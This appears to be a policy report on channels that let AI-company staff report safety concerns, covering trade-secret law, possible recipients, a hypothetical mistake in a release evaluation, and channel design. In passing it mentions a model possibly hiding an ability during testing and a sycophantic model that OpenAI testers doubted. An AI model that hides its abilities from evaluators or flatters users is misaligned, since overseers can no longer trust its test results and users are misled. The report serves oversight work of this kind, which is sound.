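### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to object to a law that protects every disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, under such a law, a developer could obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. A public account of how a model helps make a weapon could also teach someone else to make one.

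Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people cannot be sued or prosecuted for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators, and it does not by itself stop an employer from firing someone for the disclosure.

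SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. But if no law has been broken and the report contains a trade secret, the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets might not apply, and the company could still threaten to sue. The employee could reduce the legal risk by describing the test and its result without explaining how the model works, but the claim might then be harder to check.

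Bullock and Arnold propose a designated government office or hotline that can store sensitive reports securely and pass them to the right officials. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, if companies remain worried, lawmakers could protect only reports made to that office. Fewer people would then learn companies' secrets, but if the office misjudged a warning, the person who reported it would not be protected in taking it to anyone else.

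In the EU, a report that meets the Directive's conditions is lawful even if it reveals a trade secret. The authority may use the secret only as far as it needs to follow up. California exempts reports by covered employees from its public records law. The attorney general may share them with other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

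### Which recipients could act on a report

To deal with a technical warning, an outside body needs staff who understand it, a secure way to handle it, and the power to make the developer respond.

| Recipient | Technical staff | Secure handling | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Needs access to AI specialists | Exempt from public records law; no specific duty to protect the reporter's identity | Can sue over violations of SB 53; no clear mandate if no law was broken |
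| California Office of Emergency Services | Needs access to AI specialists | Strict limits on access to companies' reports about internal use of models | No clear power to make a company change course |
| SEC | Specialists in finance | Accepts anonymous tips | Strong, but only over securities law |
| EU AI Office | Has its own AI specialists | Encrypted, anonymous inbox | Can evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the market |
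| Proposed US regulator | Would depend on its budget and recruitment | Not yet settled | Could block dangerous models |

The AI Office comes closest to meeting all three needs. It could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little record of how it treats warnings from insiders.

California's SB 53 mainly added protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law, and these are the reports that recipients have the least clear power to act on. A covered employee can now report such a risk to the attorney general, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. SB 53 also protects reports to any "federal authority", but no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. An official could still warn others in government or ask the company questions, which might be enough if its executives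 had not heard of the problem.

All three main federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. An evaluator who already knew the model could probably understand an engineer's warning faster than a lawyer in a distant office could. The engineer would still need legal protection for that conversation.

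People who are unsure whether they have seen anything dangerous can seek advice before they report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone who is holding back for lack of solid data. The experts cannot inspect the model or make the company answer questions, and the federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover what insiders tell them. Insiders therefore have to ask in general terms, for example whether a certain pattern of test scores would suggest that a model is hiding an ability.

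## Design of internal and external channels for AI safety concerns

A reporting channel at an AI developer has to handle cases like this hypothetical one. A company plans to release version 9 of a model in ten working days. While fixing a storage fault, an engineer opens the log of a safety evaluation that measures whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and she sees that it was run on version 7. The company has since trained the model further on chemistry, so version 9 could be more dangerous. She is not on the safety team and cannot open its report, so she doesn't know whether the team repeated the evaluation.

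The cause may be a mix-up of two file names, which may not break any law. The case is realistic, since insiders at OpenAI have said that testers examined earlier versions of models than those the company released.

### Where a weak channel loses the report

The engineer's company has a hotline, a compliance team and a policy against retaliation, but her concern could still fail at any of the six steps from her noticing a problem to the company answering her.

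| Step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noticed | She assumes that the safety team already knows |
| Reported | The hotline's categories are fraud, harassment and theft, so she doubts that it is meant for her |
| Triaged | A contractor's operator writes "test used old software", and a compliance officer gives it low priority |
| Investigated | The officer asks the head of evaluations, who truthfully replies that the team finished every required test |
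| Acted on | The executive who approves the release never hears of the question |
| Answered | Compliance closes the case on day six and sends a standard message of thanks |

Some of these failures have happened elsewhere. Telephone operators differed widely in how well they recorded Soltes's invented concerns, and FBI lawyers judged the Moussaoui request from a supervisor's oral summary.

Fixing only one step would not help much. If a concern has a 70% chance of getting through each of the five steps after someone notices the problem, it has a 17% chance of getting through them all (0.7^5). Making one step perfect raises this to 24%, while improving every step to 90% raises it to 59%. Speeki, which has a commercial interest because it sells assessments of reporting systems, also argues that a company gains little assurance by closing some gaps and leaving others.

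### A specification for the internal channel

The closest existing model is ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of international guidelines that divides the work into receiving, assessing and addressing reports, and then concluding cases. The guidelines apply to any organisation, so an AI developer has to work out how to deal with model versions and release dates. Nobody can certify a company against them, because they are advice rather than requirements. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes recommendations specific to AI, mainly for legislators.

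In the table below, "AI case" means an event at an AI developer, or testimony from AI company staff, supports the element. "Analogy" means the support comes only from other fields or from theory. Even the AI cases are single events or a few people's accounts, not tests of what works.

| Element | What the developer should do | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Accept hazards that break no rule | OpenAI's testers had doubts about a sycophantic model that no rule forbade | AI case |
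| Recipients | Offer several, including one outside the management line | OpenAI executives put release dates ahead of two employees' security warning | AI case |
| Intake form | Ask for the facts an investigator needs first | Most companies had to ask Soltes for basic details | Analogy |
| Anonymous contact | Exchange messages with reporters who give no name | Reporters return to 31% of anonymous hotline reports | Analogy |
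| Investigators | Use people who understand the claim and have no stake in it | SEC staff did not understand the Madoff memo | Analogy |
| Deadlines | Tie them to the release date | Nuclear regulators' objections could take 27 weeks | Analogy |
| Escalation | Send grave, unresolved concerns to the board in the reporter's own words | FBI lawyers never saw the case agent's report | Analogy |
| Answer | Tell the reporter the finding and the reasons | AI staff suspect that reporting would be ineffective | AI case |
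| Aftercare | Watch for retaliation for at least a year | An AI insider expects "subtle, indirect consequences" | AI case |
| Published counts | Report outcomes every year | 54% of Dutch companies in one study publish statistics | Analogy |
| Test reports | Send invented concerns through the channel | Soltes found obstacles at 21% of companies | Analogy |

AIWI collected the two pieces of staff testimony in the table, from interviews and an anonymous survey.

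ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, including risks to public safety. The mistaken evaluation would qualify, but the engineer may not want to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. ISO accepts names such as "raise a concern", and a developer should use one. The scope should also include warnings that safety staff give as part of their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could otherwise argue that these people were "merely doing their job" and had no claim to protection.

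An engineer with a safety concern about a release should be able to take it to her manager, a technical safety contact or someone who does not report to the executives responsible for that release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests that internal auditors, who can take a case to the board, could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though it acknowledges that this is not a typical role for them. Many auditors would struggle to read an evaluation log, so they should receive the report and appoint a technical investigator from another team.

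**The intake form.** The form needs only a few questions, which the engineer could answer in ten minutes:

- *What did you see?* A log in which the biological weapons evaluation loads version 7.
- *When?* She opened the log on Monday. The evaluation ran three weeks earlier.
- *Which model or run?* The job number, and the two version numbers.
- *Which records would confirm it?* The log, and the digital fingerprints of the file the team tested and the file due for release.
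- *Who else could know?* The two people who started the run.
- *How urgent is it?* The release is in ten working days.
- *How sure are you?* About 60%, because the team may have repeated the evaluation.

The last question helps the desk tell strong reports from weak ones, which investigators in Takáts's model of bank reporting could not do. Staff should be able to answer "I don't know" to every question, because compulsory fields blocked some of Soltes's test reports and many employees hesitate to speak without solid data.

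**Investigation and deadlines.** A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. If the fingerprint of the file the team tested differs from that of the file due for release, the team tested something other than the release model. The check might take an hour, but the investigator has to secure the log first in case someone deletes or changes it. ISO advises handlers to consider securing evidence before they notify the people concerned, according to WeMoral's *ISO 37002*, a guide from a company that advises on the standard.

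Existing deadlines are too slow for a concern about an upcoming release. ISO suggests an automatic acknowledgement followed by a personal message within three working days, and the EU requires an answer within three months. OpenAI's 30-day limit would expire after the release and covers only misconduct. A better rule would have a person reply within one working day and an investigator decide within five whether the concern could affect the release. No study supports these exact numbers, but the US nuclear regulator resolved two trial objections in an average of 7.5 business days.

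If a safety concern is still unresolved on the release date, the executive who wants to go ahead should sign a short statement of the reasons, with a copy to the board the same day. Raising a concern would not automatically stop the release, but the executive would have to take responsibility for going ahead without resolving it.

Ganz and Koch want the channel to be independent of executives and the legal team, ideally with the board in charge. They also want the person who reported the concern to get monthly updates and directors to get quarterly reports. Quarterly reports are useful for spotting patterns, but when a model's release is weeks away, they come too late to address a particular hazard.

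OpenAI's safety procedure includes checking whether decision-makers have enough information. This suits the engineer's case well, because the executive believes the team tested version 9. But OpenAI promises to tell the engineer only that the review has ended. She should also receive the finding and the reasons, and have one chance to appeal to a board member. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed zero for both appeals and year-long monitoring for retaliation after an investigation.

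A developer should publish how many safety concerns it received, how many it confirmed, how many changed a decision, how long it took to answer them, and how many of the people who raised them later left. It should give totals for the whole company, because reports are so few that a count for a team of six could expose someone. ISO advises that an absence of reports "should lead to questions about the system's effectiveness", as Speeki quotes it. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), found that companies with more mature programs generally received more reports per employee.

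Sending the desk invented reports as tests can show whether it wrongly drops valid concerns, which ordinary statistics cannot show. If the desk drops one valid report in five, four tests a year have a 59% chance of catching at least one such error (1 − 0.8^4), and 12 tests have a 93% chance. Some of the tests should be technical and badly written, as real concerns often are. The organiser should stop each test once the desk has passed the report on, so that nobody investigates an invented fault.

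With these elements in place, the engineer files her report anonymously from her own phone on day one. A technical reader asks for the job number on day two, and an investigator compares the fingerprints on day three. If the safety team has already repeated the evaluation on version 9, the investigator tells the engineer and closes the case after a few hours' work. If not, the executive learns of the mistake with a week left to repeat the evaluation.

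### A specification for an external channel

Now suppose the investigator confirms the mistake, but the company decides that versions 7 and 9 are similar enough and keeps its release date. The board agrees. The engineer thinks they are wrong and goes to an outside body. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, what her job is and whether the company has broken its own framework.

The case for all four elements of the external channel relies only on analogy, because no outside body has a long record of handling insiders' warnings about AI models.

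| Element | What the outside body should do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to judge | Employ AI specialists and be able to demand records | The SEC could have checked Madoff's trades with the clearing house |
| Secure handling | Collect sensitive details only when it needs them | NASA returns the strip that identifies a pilot |
| Linking | Compare new reports with earlier ones | The FBI never connected the Phoenix memo with Moussaoui |
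| Mass filers | Limit the time spent on any one sender | Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in 2025 |

The outside body could begin by asking the company only for the digital fingerprints of the version it tested and the version it plans to release. If the fingerprints differ, that would confirm the engineer's account without revealing how either model works. Deciding whether the difference matters is harder and requires specialists, who might ask the company to repeat the evaluation while they watch. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving such reports have technical expertise or ready access to it.

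For security, a reporter's first message should contain the company, the model, the type of test and the claim, but no model weights or dangerous test questions. If the specialists need more, they can arrange a meeting or an encrypted transfer. Storing the reporter's identity separately from the report would let most of the specialists work without knowing who the reporter is.

An outside body also needs to know that an anonymous sender works at the company. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes tools for this from a Harvard University lab. With one tool, an employee sends a harmless-looking message, such as a grocery list containing a hidden code, from a work address. A server checks the email's cryptographic signature to confirm where it came from. However, an employer searching for leakers could also look for such messages.

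The same project built software for matching reports. It splits each encrypted report among several servers, which release the pieces only when enough reports share a company and an issue label. One suggested label is "AI safety", which at a large developer would match the engineer's report with almost any other safety concern. A narrower label might miss a report from a contractor who noticed that the published scores for versions 7 and 9 were identical to the last decimal place. TIME describes a plan by Gibson of Psst, the nonprofit that runs the escrow, to match reports using a secure language model, so that a human lawyer would read a report only after a match. This might find the contractor's report, but the engineer and the contractor would both have to trust the software.

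When a model is about to be released, the outside body should read each report immediately and match it with other reports only to add evidence. The fields on the intake form would help with matching, because two reports that name the same model and test are easy to compare.

Mass filing is a growing problem for any open channel, since anyone can use a chatbot to write hundreds of plausible reports. Suppose the body receives 1,000 reports, 600 of them from two people, and can read 450 carefully. If it chooses at random, each of the other 400 has a 45% chance of a careful reading. If it reads at most 20 from any one sender, it can read all 400, plus 40 from the two prolific senders. One person should skim the rest of each prolific sender's reports for anything new. The body should not block such senders, because a persistent sender may be right, as Markopolos was in his five warnings about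 Madoff.

### Staffing the internal channel

The workload inside a developer is probably modest. Assume 5,000 staff, 1.5 reports a year for every 100 of them, one safety concern in every five reports, and 40 hours of work on each concern. The company would receive 75 reports, 15 of them about safety, and would spend

5,000 × 0.015 × 0.2 × 40 = 600 hours

on those 15, or about a third of one person's working year. The reporting rate is close to the median of 1.65 that NAVEX found for 2025, but the share about safety and the hours per case are guesses. Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

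| Assumption changed | Safety concerns a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 600 |
| 0.67 reports per 100 staff, roughly the European rate | 7 | 268 |
| 2.36 per 100, the median where companies log every route | 24 | 944 |
| 13.6 per 100, the top of NAVEX's middle 80% | 136 | 5,440 |
| 0.69% of reports about safety, as for product safety elsewhere | 0.5 | 21 |
| Half of reports about safety | 38 | 1,500 |
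| 120 hours per concern | 15 | 1,800 |
| 2.36 per 100, half about safety, 120 hours each | 59 | 7,080 |

The European rate comes from WeMoral. The share of reports about safety is the least certain number. Staff at an AI developer probably have more to report about dangerous models than staff at an average company have about faulty products, but no developer has published that share. Even the scenario in the last row would require only about four full-time people.

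Some months will also be much busier than average. If 15 concerns arrive independently and at random over a year, there is about a 37% chance that at least one month brings four or more. Four would take 160 hours, a full month's work for one person. Concerns are likely to cluster before releases, which makes such months more common. A developer therefore needs at least two trained investigators, which also helps when one of them worked on the model in question.

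Hiding who reported a concern would require extra reviews. If the 15 concerns are about 15 of the company's 60 evaluations, reviewing a random fifth of the other 45, in line with Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, would add nine reviews and 360 hours. But someone would have reported a concern about 15 of the 24 reviewed evaluations, so the extra reviews would only partly hide who reported.

### Trade-offs

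Anonymity encourages some people to report, but it makes their reports harder to investigate and the people harder to protect. ISO advises companies to explain this to staff. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2022) leaves each company to decide whether to accept anonymous reports. AI developers should accept them, because many valid hotline reports are anonymous. But an engineer who reports anonymously may still be easy to identify if system records show that only six people opened the relevant log. A confidential report, in which one recipient knows her name and is not allowed to pass it on, might then protect her better. The recipient could check her next performance review and pay rise for signs of retaliation, which nobody can do for an unknown reporter.

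A wide scope will bring in more weak reports, but a short first check can limit the extra work. Suppose an open invitation triples the number of safety concerns from 15 to 45, and reviewers can settle 30 of them with a four-hour check each. The other 15 still take 40 hours each, including the check, so the total rises from 600 hours to 720. A hurried reviewer may dismiss a true concern, so someone who does not know the first decision should reread a random sample of the dismissed reports every year, or all 30 if time allows.

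Companies understandably want to hear of problems before a regulator does. According to AIWI, three quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter at work. A rule requiring everyone to do so would therefore mainly affect the minority with a reason not to, such as a boss who is part of the problem. It could also use up the engineer's ten working days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* pairs its internal steps for outside evaluators with protection for reporting serious risks to the authorities, particularly if the agreed process fails. The same approach would suit employees, with internal reporting recommended but not required for protection. Staff also need to know which authorities they can go to. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and EU rules for them.

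Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects direct disclosure to the public when the danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody deals with persistent wrongdoing. They do not recommend this protection for US law because it has no precedent there. Public disclosure can also reveal how to misuse a model, so an outside body that responds quickly to reports would be a safer alternative.

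Rewards for reporting are the weakest fit for AI safety, because a lawful but dangerous release incurs no penalty from which to pay them. A bonus from the employer could make colleagues suspect a reporter's motives, and it could tempt someone to delay reporting a small fault until it was serious enough to earn a larger bonus. Safety researchers are already paid to find hazards.

Covering a reporter's losses avoids most of these problems. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Losing that equity would cost an engineer roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. A guarantee that she would keep it, along with money for a lawyer, would probably do more to help her speak than a modest bonus, without giving her a reason to exaggerate.
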